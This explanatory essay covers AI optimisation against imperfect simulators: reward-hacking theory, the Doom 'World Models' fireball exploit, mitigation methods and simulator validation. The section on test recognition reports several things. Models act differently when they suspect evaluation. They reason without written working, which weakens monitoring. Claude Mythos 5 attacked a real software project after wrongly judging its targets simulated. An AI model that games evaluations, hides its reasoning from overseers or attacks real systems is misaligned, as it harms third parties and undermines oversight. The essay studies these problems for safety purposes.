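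The paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be redescribed as a case of reward hacking. The redescription keeps the world's true transition rule but uses a faulty measure, which rewards whatever situations the worse decision rule visits more often than the better one. That measure also puts the two decision rules in the wrong order. The reverse doesn't always work. If a measure counts only actions, such as the number of forms an office files, a simulator that gets the consequences wrong still ranks every decision rule correctly.

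### Why almost any error is exploitable

The paper's main theorem applies to any set of decision rules that contains at least one rule together with every slight adjustment to its probabilities. On such a set, a simulator is exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of rules differently from the world, and neither the simulator nor the world gives every rule the same score.

Two rankings that are not identical must differ over some pair of rules. Either they put the pair in opposite orders, which is exploitation by definition, or one has a tie where the other does not. The theorem shows that whenever two rankings differ over a tie, they also put some other pair in opposite orders.

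More worryingly, the reversals can occur even among rules that a sensible optimiser might produce. The theorem still applies if the set contains only rules that come close to the best achievable result, however close the developer requires them to be. It also applies to rules that almost never act at random.

The proof compares the gradient of the return in the simulator with its gradient in the real world. A decision rule is a list of probabilities, and the gradient gives the combination of small changes to them that raises the return fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the rule raises the simulated return while lowering the real one.

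Suppose a city can spend money on buses and on road repairs (the figures are invented). In the simulator, an extra million saves 3 units of delay if spent on buses and 1 if spent on repairs. In reality, it saves 1 if spent on buses and 3 if spent on repairs. The simulator correctly predicts that more spending on either one reduces delay. But moving a million from repairs to buses raises the simulated saving by 2 and reduces the true saving by 2.

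If the simulator ranks any rules wrongly, it has reversals in every small region of the set, including any region the developer examines. The paper shows this using the fact that the return is always a ratio of two polynomials in the rule's probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions point in the same direction throughout a small region, they do so everywhere, and the two rankings are identical.

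A developer cannot tell from the theorem whether an optimiser will reach a reversal. If the city has new money to spend, following the simulator's gradient means putting 3 million into buses for every million into repairs. The simulator predicts a saving of 10, and the city saves 6. This is an improvement, though not the best use of the money. If the budget is fixed, the optimiser will keep moving money from repairs to buses until the simulator stops predicting a gain. Optimising against an imperfect simulator can therefore help while there are easy gains to make and do harm once only trade-offs remain.

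The theorem also doesn't give the size of a reversal. In the paper's examples, where no rule could earn more than 10, one faulty simulator allowed a reversal of 0.3 and another a reversal of 2. The theorem doesn't cover short lists of policies either, and a faulty simulator can still rank five candidates correctly.

### The safe horizon

To deal with size, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. A reversal now counts only if the world prefers one rule by more than ε and the simulator prefers the other by more than ε. The accuracy of the simulator is δ, the largest error that it makes in the probability of any event at the next step, over every possible state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal beyond the tolerance can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is no greater than

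$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The effective horizon is the total weight that discounting gives to all present and future steps. With γ = 0.9, it is 10, so 10 is also the most any rule can earn.

For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. But a fixed tolerance is stricter at long horizons, because the maximum return grows with the horizon. If the designer instead accepts reversals worth up to a tenth of the maximum return, the same inequality allows about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 for an error of 0.0001.

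The paper's worst case has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a dead end that gives none. The safe action keeps the agent in the rewarding state, while the risky action has a 1% chance at each step of sending it to the dead end. The simulator swaps the effects of the two actions. Its probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point, an error that would be hard to notice in any single step, but an agent that relies on it will choose the risky action. With a horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 11/1.1, or 10. With a horizon of 101, the safe action is worth 101 and the risky one 101/2, or 50.5, so the agent loses half the reward it could have earned.

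The guarantee is also weaker than the phrase "tolerated reversal of 1" suggests. Suppose rule A is worth 10 in the world and rule B is worth 8.2, but the simulator scores them at 9 and 9.1. The definition doesn't count this reversal, because the simulator scores B only 0.1 higher. But an optimiser picks the higher score however small the lead, so it picks B and loses 1.8. In general, if no score is wrong by more than some amount, choosing the top score can lose up to twice that amount. Unlike the overrating of the best of 1,000 normal errors, this limit does not grow with the number of rules the optimiser tries.

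### Could anyone measure the error for an economy?

The long horizons in climate policy make the requirement severe. DICE's discount factor of 0.985 a year gives an effective horizon of about 67 years, and Stern's 0.999 gives 1,000 years. In a simulator with yearly steps and a tolerance of 1, the worst-case error could be at most about 0.0002 with DICE's discount factor and 0.000001 with Stern's.

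Nobody could confirm such figures by observation. Estimating the probability of a single fifty-fifty event to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 repetitions, and estimating it to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 96 million. An economy is in any given state only once. The error also has to be small for every action in every state, including taxes that no country has tried. No number of successful forecasts can show that the worst-case error is small, although a failed forecast can show that it is large, as when Mi and colleagues' simulator missed the contraction of 2020.

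The measure also suits an economy badly because it compares probabilities and ignores how far apart two outcomes are. A simulator that predicts exactly 2% growth when the true figure is 2.01% has the maximum error of 1, the same as if it had predicted a collapse. For that error, the formula allows a horizon of two steps. Sorting outcomes into broad bands would help, and the theorem already assumes a finite number of states, but the result would depend on where the bands begin and end.

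Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue for a less demanding standard. They would judge a simulator mainly in the situations that plausible decision rules lead to, often with a measure that penalises large errors more than small ones. In their example, a simulator of a room leaves out the static playing on a television. It predicts the room badly but can still value every decision correctly. This standard would be more practical for an economy, but it would still require evidence about what happens under the new policy.

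The safe horizon is therefore more useful as a warning about long horizons than as a guarantee of safety. It explains precisely why a simulator that forecasts next year well may be unsuitable for comparing policies over a century.

### Fireballs in a learned game

The best-known experimental case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a task based on the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

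Ha and Schmidhuber began by recording an agent moving at random in a video game. From the recordings, one neural network learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list from the current one and the agent's action. Together, the networks formed a playable imitation of the game. The researchers then trained a very simple controller entirely inside this imitation before it played the real game.

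In early runs, the controller found a way to move that sometimes stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It could also put out fireballs by moving in certain ways, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems. Neither trick worked in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber's conference paper on the same work, explains that such a controller usually visits situations far from the training data, where the learned model is wrong.

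The researchers could adjust the randomness of the imitation with a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in both games:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, and the best previously reported score was 820. Someone who chose the temperature by the score in the learned game would have chosen 0.10, which produced the worst of the five controllers in the real game.

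The failure at temperature 0.10 differs from the fireball trick. The imitation monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any behaviour earned a nearly perfect score. In the theorem's terms, the simulator was close to trivial. The controller had no error to seek out and no reason to learn to dodge. A very high score can therefore mean either that a system has found a flaw or that the simulator no longer tests anything.

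The experiment also shows that an imperfect simulator can be good enough. At a temperature of 1.15, a controller that had never played the real game beat the previous best score. Ha and Schmidhuber could find this setting because testing a controller in the real game took minutes and harmed nobody.

Dann and colleagues recently pointed out that training usually minimises a simulator's average error, so a simulator can be 99% accurate and still fail at one crucial step, which an optimiser can learn to repeat. In their method, an adversary looks for the decision rule whose simulated and real returns differ most, and the simulator then trains on data from the situations the rule reaches. In control tasks, this cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for decisions. Rules trained only in the improved simulator came close to the best possible performance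 in the real environment.

They also proved that the adversary's search is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. So looking for a simulator's errors is the same kind of task as looking for a good decision rule, which helps explain why methods that do one so often end up doing the other. But the adversary needs real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones, which the researchers had for a small control task but a government would not have for an untried tax.

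### When a system recognises the test

The Doom controller exploited its simulator without recognising that it was in one. A more capable system may recognise that its situation is artificial and behave differently as a result. The score can then be misleading even if the simulator predicts every consequence correctly.

Suppose an AI system handles a crisis well 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of simulated crises and 10% of real ones, it will handle about 98% of the simulated crises well and 82% of the real ones. Its failure rate in real crises is about ten times its rate in the simulator, and a more accurate model of the crisis would not eliminate the difference.

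This problem affects systems that act inside the simulated world. If a system instead submits a fixed list of tax rates, a government would adopt the same rates that the simulator scored, whatever the system suspected when it wrote them.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of episodes in one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. That figure includes every episode in which the model raised the question, whether or not it concluded that it was in a test or acted on that conclusion. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

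Counts of written suspicion may also miss some cases, because models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. AISI found that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers expected.

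Anthropic has tried to detect when its models suspect a test but don't write that down, by examining their internal workings. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. But Anthropic reports little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

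Two studies by other developers had conflicting results. In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Removing references to a test led to more covert rule-breaking and adding them led to less, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that suspecting a test can make a model behave better.

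In November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less well in a safety test than in similar cases from real programming work. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones.

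The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions and so had reason to distrust the warnings. The guesses were not assigned at random, so a model that took the warnings seriously for some other reason may also have been more likely to guess correctly. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. Still, a developer cannot simply lower a system's score when it recognises a test, because recognition may not always raise the score.

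A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a simulation. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose members had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

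Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the system has written that nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the system suspected a test, because it may have behaved well for that reason.

None of these studies put a model in charge of a simulated economy, but economic simulators contain many clues that they aren't real. The language-model agent that set restrictions in a simulated epidemic received case numbers and its own memories each week, while a real official would also have had phone calls, newspapers and complaints from business owners. Adding detail would remove some clues but might introduce others. OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated software can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations, and that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial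 to the next.

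## Ways to limit exploitation

Nobody can make a simulator of an economy accurate enough to rule out exploitation, so developers try to limit the harm from its remaining errors. They can lower the scores of decisions for which the simulator's predictions are uncertain, test decisions in several simulators, repair the simulator where it is least accurate, or search less extensively for high-scoring decisions. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and puzzles. The "real" environment in those experiments is usually another program, so researchers can check a result within minutes.

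### Penalising uncertainty

Optimisers tend to head for situations missing from a learned world model's training records, where the model is least reliable. Pessimistic planning makes those situations less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *u* estimates how wrong the model may be about what happens next, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that if *u* is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a decision rule's penalised score never exceeds its true return. But nobody can guarantee such a *u* without knowing how the world actually works, so in practice they used a rough substitute. They trained several neural networks on the same records, each of which predicts a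 range of possible next states, and set *u* to the width of the widest range. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is more common to use the disagreement between the networks.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) halts a simulated run and gives the agent a large penalty if the predictions of any two of its four models differ by more than a set amount. Kidambi and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking robots. Without the safeguard, true performance on three of them could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of optimisation. With it, true performance rose almost steadily, and the simulator's predictions never exceeded it by much.

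A penalty can change which option is chosen. In the congestion charge example, suppose three models fitted to the same traffic records predict how many hours of delay each charge would save. The penalty for each charge is the gap between its highest and lowest predictions (all figures are invented).

| Charge | Predictions | Average | Penalty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95, 100, 105 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
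| 10 | 110, 150, 190 | 150 | 80 | 70 |

The charge of 10 has the better average, but the charge of 5 has the better penalised score. The charge of 5 is also better in the actual city, where it saves 60 hours, compared with 40 for the charge of 10. The models' predictions for the higher charge differ because the records contain no similar charge.

However, the penalty worked here by luck, because none of the three models includes the side streets. The models differ only in how many drivers they predict will stay away. If they had predicted 145, 150 and 155 hours for the charge of 10, that charge would have had a penalised score of 140, and the city would have chosen it.

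### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores from a panel of language-model judges can detect an error that all the judges share. The same argument applies to simulators. Suppose every simulator in a panel gives a decision a score of 150. The decision may be worth 150, or it may be worth 40 with every simulator overrating it by 110. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the panel.

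Adding members to a panel also helps less than one might expect. If *J* judges make errors of the same typical size, with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is only as good as averaging this many independent judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much error language models share when they simulate people. Six models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. About two thirds of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared one country with another. Disagreement between the models was also a better sign of error in these comparisons than in estimates for a single country. A wrong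 comparison showed more disagreement than a correct one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single-country estimates.

This is mildly encouraging, because scoring also depends on comparisons. But Zerhoudi compared countries rather than policies, and the missing side streets distort some policies' scores more than others. Disagreement was also far from a sufficient check. Setting aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement reduced the share that were wrong only from 63.7% to 54.8%. Both figures exclude comparisons too uncertain to judge.

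Disagreement between versions of a world model may be least informative about the model's errors in the situations an optimiser is most likely to reach. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement was a useful guide to errors near the training data but a worse one further away. It remained informative in some other tests on unfamiliar data.

Optimisation can also exploit errors that several evaluators share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained language models against groups of reward models, which are learned models of human preferences. Using a group reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors. Groups whose members differed from the start of training did better than groups whose members differed only in the last stage. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*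 (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems using scores from several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first but later fell while the scores kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

*When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026) describes a more targeted check. The modeller replaces a suspect part of the model with a more flexible version, refits that part to the data, and calculates how far the original version could have shifted the answer. This can reveal an error that every model shares, but only if the modeller knows which part to suspect.

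### Varying the simulator on purpose

Developers can also make the simulators differ deliberately. With randomisation, they draw new parameter values for each run and look for the decision rule with the best average result. With worst-case optimisation, they judge each rule by its result in the least favourable version. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the two aims as

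$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J(\pi,m)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi}\;\min_{m}\; J(\pi,m)$$

where *m* is one version of the simulator and *J*(π, *m*) is the return of decision rule π in that version.

The two can choose differently. Suppose the city adds side streets to its simulator but doesn't know how many drivers will use them:

| Charge | No drivers go round | Some do | Many do | Average | Worst case |
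|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | 150 | 95 | 40 | 95 | 40 |

The charge of 10 does better on average, but the charge of 5 does better in the worst case. Many drivers in this city do take detours to avoid the charge, so the cautious choice of 5 is right. If none did, the city would lose 50 hours by choosing 5 over 10.

Adding the side streets mattered more than the choice between the two methods. If the developers had kept the old simulator and varied the strength of the drivers' response by 20% in either direction, the charge of 5 would have saved between 80 and 120 hours and the charge of 10 between 120 and 180. The higher charge would have saved more hours in every version, so the test would not have revealed the effect of the missing side streets. Trott and colleagues' calibration test of their pandemic policies had the same limitation, since it could not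 show the effect of anything the simulator left out.

Worst-case optimisation also requires someone to decide which versions are possible. Dann and colleagues note that these methods often need a known set of possible rules for the world, which isn't available when the simulator is learned. The chosen set may be too narrow to include the true version, or so wide that it includes one in which every change ends badly, in which case the best worst-case policy will always be to do nothing.

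### Replaying the decision elsewhere

Replay tests a finished decision in a simulator that played no part in choosing it, as Dubey and colleagues did with their geoengineering strategy. If the decision's advantage disappears, it may have depended on an error in the original simulator, although the second simulator may instead be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this kind of failure with reward models. After too much optimisation, improvements measured by one reward model did not appear in another, even though both had learned from the same data.

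Replaying a decision in a second simulator takes few resources, but it is informative only if the second simulator makes different errors. A model built by another team from different data or a different theory is therefore a better test than a retrained copy of the first. Replay also becomes less useful with repetition. A developer who replays a thousand decisions and keeps the one that does best in both simulators has optimised against both, and may have chosen a decision that exploits an error they share.

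### Repairing the simulator

Dann and colleagues' policy-aware simulator learning tries to remove the errors that a decision rule could exploit. It treats training as a game between the simulator and an adversary:

$$\min_{\text{sim}}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J_{\text{world}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big|$$

The adversary picks the decision rule π that makes this gap largest, and training the simulator on the resulting data narrows it. In one demonstration, an agent had to cross a room through a narrow opening in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it off course. Random movements produced little data from the opening. The adversary directed data collection there, and the retrained simulator learned to predict the wind.

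This can make the simulator less accurate elsewhere. For a simulated pendulum, the error in the most sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The accuracy tests also favoured the new method, because it could collect more data from sensitive situations. The standard simulator had only the original records, which under-represented those situations.

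A fairer experiment let both methods take a million steps in the real environment. The researchers then trained new decision rules entirely inside each finished simulator. Rules trained in the policy-aware simulator did well on all four tasks, but those trained in the standard one failed on three.

The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole upright, controlling a pendulum and reaching for a target with a simulated arm. These tasks are very far from social systems. Simulating a million steps of a pendulum takes only computing time, but an economy would need a million years to provide as many yearly observations. Using the adversary would also mean having a government try the policies whose effects the simulator predicted least accurately. The method seems better suited to laboratory games like Koster and colleagues' common-pool game, where researchers already alternate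 between training on clones and collecting new data from people.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) repairs a world model without collecting new data from the environment. The method finds situations where several versions of the model make different predictions, generates alternative predictions of what happens next, and has a judge choose which is more realistic. Training then makes the chosen prediction more likely. The judge has to be asked about realism because other questions can reward errors. For example, if a simulated agent reaches the exit of a maze by walking through a wall, a judge asked which route is better might choose that one, and training would reinforce the error.

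With 1,600 judgements about uncertain situations, the model's accuracy in predicting moves rose from 83.8% to 96.5% in 5-by-5 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20-by-20 mazes. Asking about randomly chosen situations instead gave 89.7% and 93.2%, so targeting uncertain situations helped much less in the larger mazes. On two simple control tasks, random choice did better when each method used its best setting. Building a model from scratch took about a million judgements to match what a model could learn from 1,000 observed moves.

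In these tests, a program rather than a person made each judgement by comparing the predictions with the true next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but did not test whether it became harder for a planner to exploit. The method also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which Shi and colleagues found can distort the probabilities of an accurate world model.

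The step from mazes to societies is even larger here than for policy-aware learning. The method is meant to correct only obvious errors, and almost anyone can see that a person shouldn't walk through a wall. An economist might notice that a simulated household spends more than it earns forever, but could easily miss that its response to a tax is half as strong as it should be. And because the method looks for errors where the models disagree, it would probably never have anyone check the side streets.

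### Searching less

The simplest precaution is to give the optimiser fewer chances to find errors in the simulation. One way is to shorten the horizon, because the safe-horizon formula shows that small errors can matter much more over many steps.

However, Ni and colleagues found that long simulated runs can work better. When a run stops early, reinforcement learning usually adds an estimate of all the rewards that would have followed, and this estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500. Their method does not penalize uncertainty and stops a run only when the models' predictions differ too much. It typically simulates 64 to 512 steps, while versions limited to short runs failed because they badly overestimated future rewards. Leaving out the later rewards would avoid this problem, but a climate policy would then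 get no credit for preventing harm in fifty years.

Comparing fewer candidates reduces the optimizer's curse, though not by much when errors are well behaved. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors are no more extreme than normal ones with variance *v*, and average zero, the average overrating of the best of *K* candidates is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Reducing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 lowers this limit by only 42%. The reduction helps far more against rare, large errors such as bugs, but a developer who considers ten tax schedules instead of a thousand will also miss most of the good ones.

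Stopping the optimisation early can preserve its initial gains, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the experiment with several evaluators, the scores were still rising when accuracy began to fall. The researchers could see the decline only because they had the correct answers.

Developers can also keep the new decision rule close to one that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested this in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, using faulty outcome measures rather than faulty simulators. Limiting changes in the situations that arose worked better than limiting changes in the actions taken. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates by a quarter of a point at every meeting for five years. Each increase is a familiar action, but together they would put the economy in a situation it has never been in.

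### The good decisions that caution rejects

This caution can rule out the best decision, which may be one that nobody has tried. Yu and colleagues measured this effect in two tests. In the first, they used records of a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. In the second, a simulated ant that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle.

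| Method | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Best run in the records | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| Best method that stayed near recorded behaviour | 1,070 | 2,333 |
| Optimisation in the learned model, no penalty | 2,971 | 14 |
| Optimisation with the penalty | 4,017 | 2,531 |

Staying near recorded behaviour never did much better than the records. Optimisation without a penalty did well in one task and failed almost completely in the other. Optimisation with the penalty did best in both, which suggests that moderate caution can be better than either extreme. But with one set of records for a hopping robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24. Those records included excellent behaviour, and simply imitating them scored 112. With similar records for two other simulated robots, the penalty did better than both alternatives.

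Too large a penalty rules out unfamiliar decisions. Ni and colleagues showed this with a choice between two options. The records covered only one, which paid off half the time. The models were about ten times as uncertain about the other option as about the familiar one. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar option, even when the other was much better. An agent without a penalty, trained on many possible values for the unfamiliar option, learned to try it briefly and then keep whichever option seemed better.

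Suppose an agent has 100 turns and a familiar option that pays off half the time, and needs ten turns to find out whether an unfamiliar option is better (the figures are invented). If the unfamiliar option pays off 90% of the time, trying it produces about 90 successes instead of 50. If it pays off 10% of the time, trying it produces about 46. The agent therefore risks losing about 4 successes to gain about 40. This calculation assumes that the agent can switch back. A government can withdraw a congestion charge after a month, but a bank run or the loss of an ice sheet may be impossible to reverse, so a large penalty makes much more sense for decisions that risk such outcomes.

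### Small trials in the real world

A trial can reveal an effect that every simulator omits. The city could introduce the charge of 10 for a month and measure delays across the whole city, including the side streets. These measurements would show the diverted traffic even if nobody had expected it.

Trials can also correct a simulator's scores. Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven countries to estimate the models' shared error on each question, then subtracted that error from the models' predictions for five other countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction could not improve comparisons between countries, because it changed both countries' predictions by the same amount. Similarly, a city that tested only the charge of 5 and corrected its simulator to match would still prefer the charge of 10, so it has to test both to find out which is better.

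Developers can adjust the level of caution during real use instead of fixing it beforehand. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that trains a set of decision rules ranging from cautious to bold, then chooses among them in the real environment according to the situation. A city could similarly prepare several charging schemes and start with the most cautious.

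A small trial may still be misleading about the effects of a large policy. If the city charges drivers at only one entrance, they can use another, so more of them will avoid the charge than if it covered every entrance. Other effects appear only when everybody takes part. If only a hundred people had AI assistants that book and cancel restaurant tables, restaurants would have no reason to charge for cancellations.

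## Who validates the simulator, and against what

Validating a simulator means testing whether its predictions hold in the real world for its intended use. When a simulator is used to score decisions, that use is ranking them. A city can test its traffic simulator by trying a congestion charge for a month and comparing the actual traffic with the predictions. Simulators of climate policy or pensions rarely get such a trial before somebody relies on them, so people have to use other evidence to judge whether to trust them.

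### Tests from weak to strong

The weakest test checks only that the program solves its equations correctly, so a program can pass it with the wrong equations. Developers often run a case whose answer they already know, as Zheng and colleagues did when their planner reproduced the Saez tax rates in an economy where the formula's assumptions hold. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that people can check code with high confidence, and that the major bottleneck is validating the mathematical model behind it.

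Fit to past data is only slightly better evidence, because the developers adjusted the parameters until the simulator matched those data. They can learn more by withholding some data during calibration and then trying to predict them, as Mi and colleagues did with household surveys from 2020–2024. But withheld data stop being an independent test once developers adjust the simulator in response to them. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes this in groundwater modelling. Modellers calibrate on one part of the record and compare the result with the other part. The match is usually poor, so they adjust the parameters again, and the whole record becomes calibration data.

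Withheld data are also usually collected under the same policies as the rest of the data. The test most like scoring an AI's decisions is to predict the effect of an untried intervention and then try it. Koster and colleagues did this by having new players test a rule designed using behavioural clones.

Once a government has adopted a decision, it can keep comparing the simulator's predictions with outcomes. Monitoring covers the whole population for as long as the policy lasts, so it can reveal responses that a trial was too small or too short to provoke. Any mistake found this way has already taken effect, though the government may still have time to correct it.

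### Two simulators with the same past

Suppose that over three years a town added buses each time it raised its parking fee, and two simulators explain the resulting fall in car trips.

| | Parking fee | Extra buses | Daily car trips avoided | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 10 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 20 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Year 3 | 3 | 30 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
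| Plan: double the fee | 6 | 30 | unknown | 1,800 | 900 |
| Plan: double the buses | 3 | 60 | unknown | 900 | 1,800 |

In simulator A, the fee accounts for the whole change, at 300 trips per unit. In simulator B, the buses account for all of it, at 30 trips per bus. Both simulators match the record perfectly, but doubling the fee is the better choice under A and doubling the buses is the better choice under B.

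Withholding the third year as a test would not have shown which simulator is more accurate, because either could have predicted it from the first two. Averaging their predictions doesn't help the town choose a plan, since the average is 1,350 trips for both. The town could find out which simulator is more accurate by changing the fee alone for a few weeks.

### Why nobody can prove a simulator right

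Oreskes and colleagues argue that people can prove a model true only in a closed system, where the description includes everything that could affect the result. Their example is an author who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the author is out because of a death in the family. The statement honestly described the author's plans but was incomplete, as is a traffic simulator without side streets.

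Models of nature are open for several reasons. Modellers never have complete data for the inputs, and they often measure a property of rock on a small scale and apply it to blocks many metres or kilometres across. The measurements also rest on assumptions. When a prediction fails, modellers know that something is wrong but may not be able to tell what. A successful prediction can be even harder to interpret, and it doesn't prove that the model is correct, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have cancelled out, as they partly did in DICE's climate equations.

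Observations can still make a model more credible, especially if they are numerous and varied. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation and treat it as a matter of degree. They object to the words "verified" and "validated" because both suggest that a model simply passes or fails. They expect the same limits to apply to economic and AI models.

The argument is sound, but it applies to every scientific theory, so it can't show which simulators deserve more trust. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) cites writers who consider validation essential and others who consider it impossible. They probably disagree largely because they mean different things by the word. Nobody can prove a simulator of an economy true, but people can check how well it has made a particular kind of prediction.

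Scoring decisions with a simulator also leaves some of its errors uncorrected, because no one can observe the outcome of a rejected decision. If the simulator overrates buses, the town will buy them and see that they fall short of the prediction, but if it underrates them, the town will reject them and never discover the mistake.

### The retracted climate-damage estimate

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published an estimate of climate damage in *Nature*. They related past changes in temperature and rainfall to economic growth in regions within countries, and estimated how many years each effect lasted. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), their central projection was that climate change would make global income 19% lower by mid-century than it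 would otherwise be, with a likely range of 11–29%. Under high emissions, they projected a loss of about 62% by 2100, roughly three times similar earlier estimates.

One of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers worried about the size of the losses and found the paper fairly convincing but had "a hard time in believing the results", according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. The reviewer approved the paper after an exchange with Kotz and colleagues.

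In November 2024, the estimate became the new damage function in the scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors that now has 147 members. Banks and regulators use these scenarios to examine how climate change might affect the financial system. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses had risen significantly. *New NGFS scenarios*, an analysis by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, put the losses at two to four times those in the previous version.

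Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found an error by removing one country at a time from the data and repeating the calculation. Removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss by 2050 from 19% to 6%, and the projected loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%. Removing any other country made little difference.

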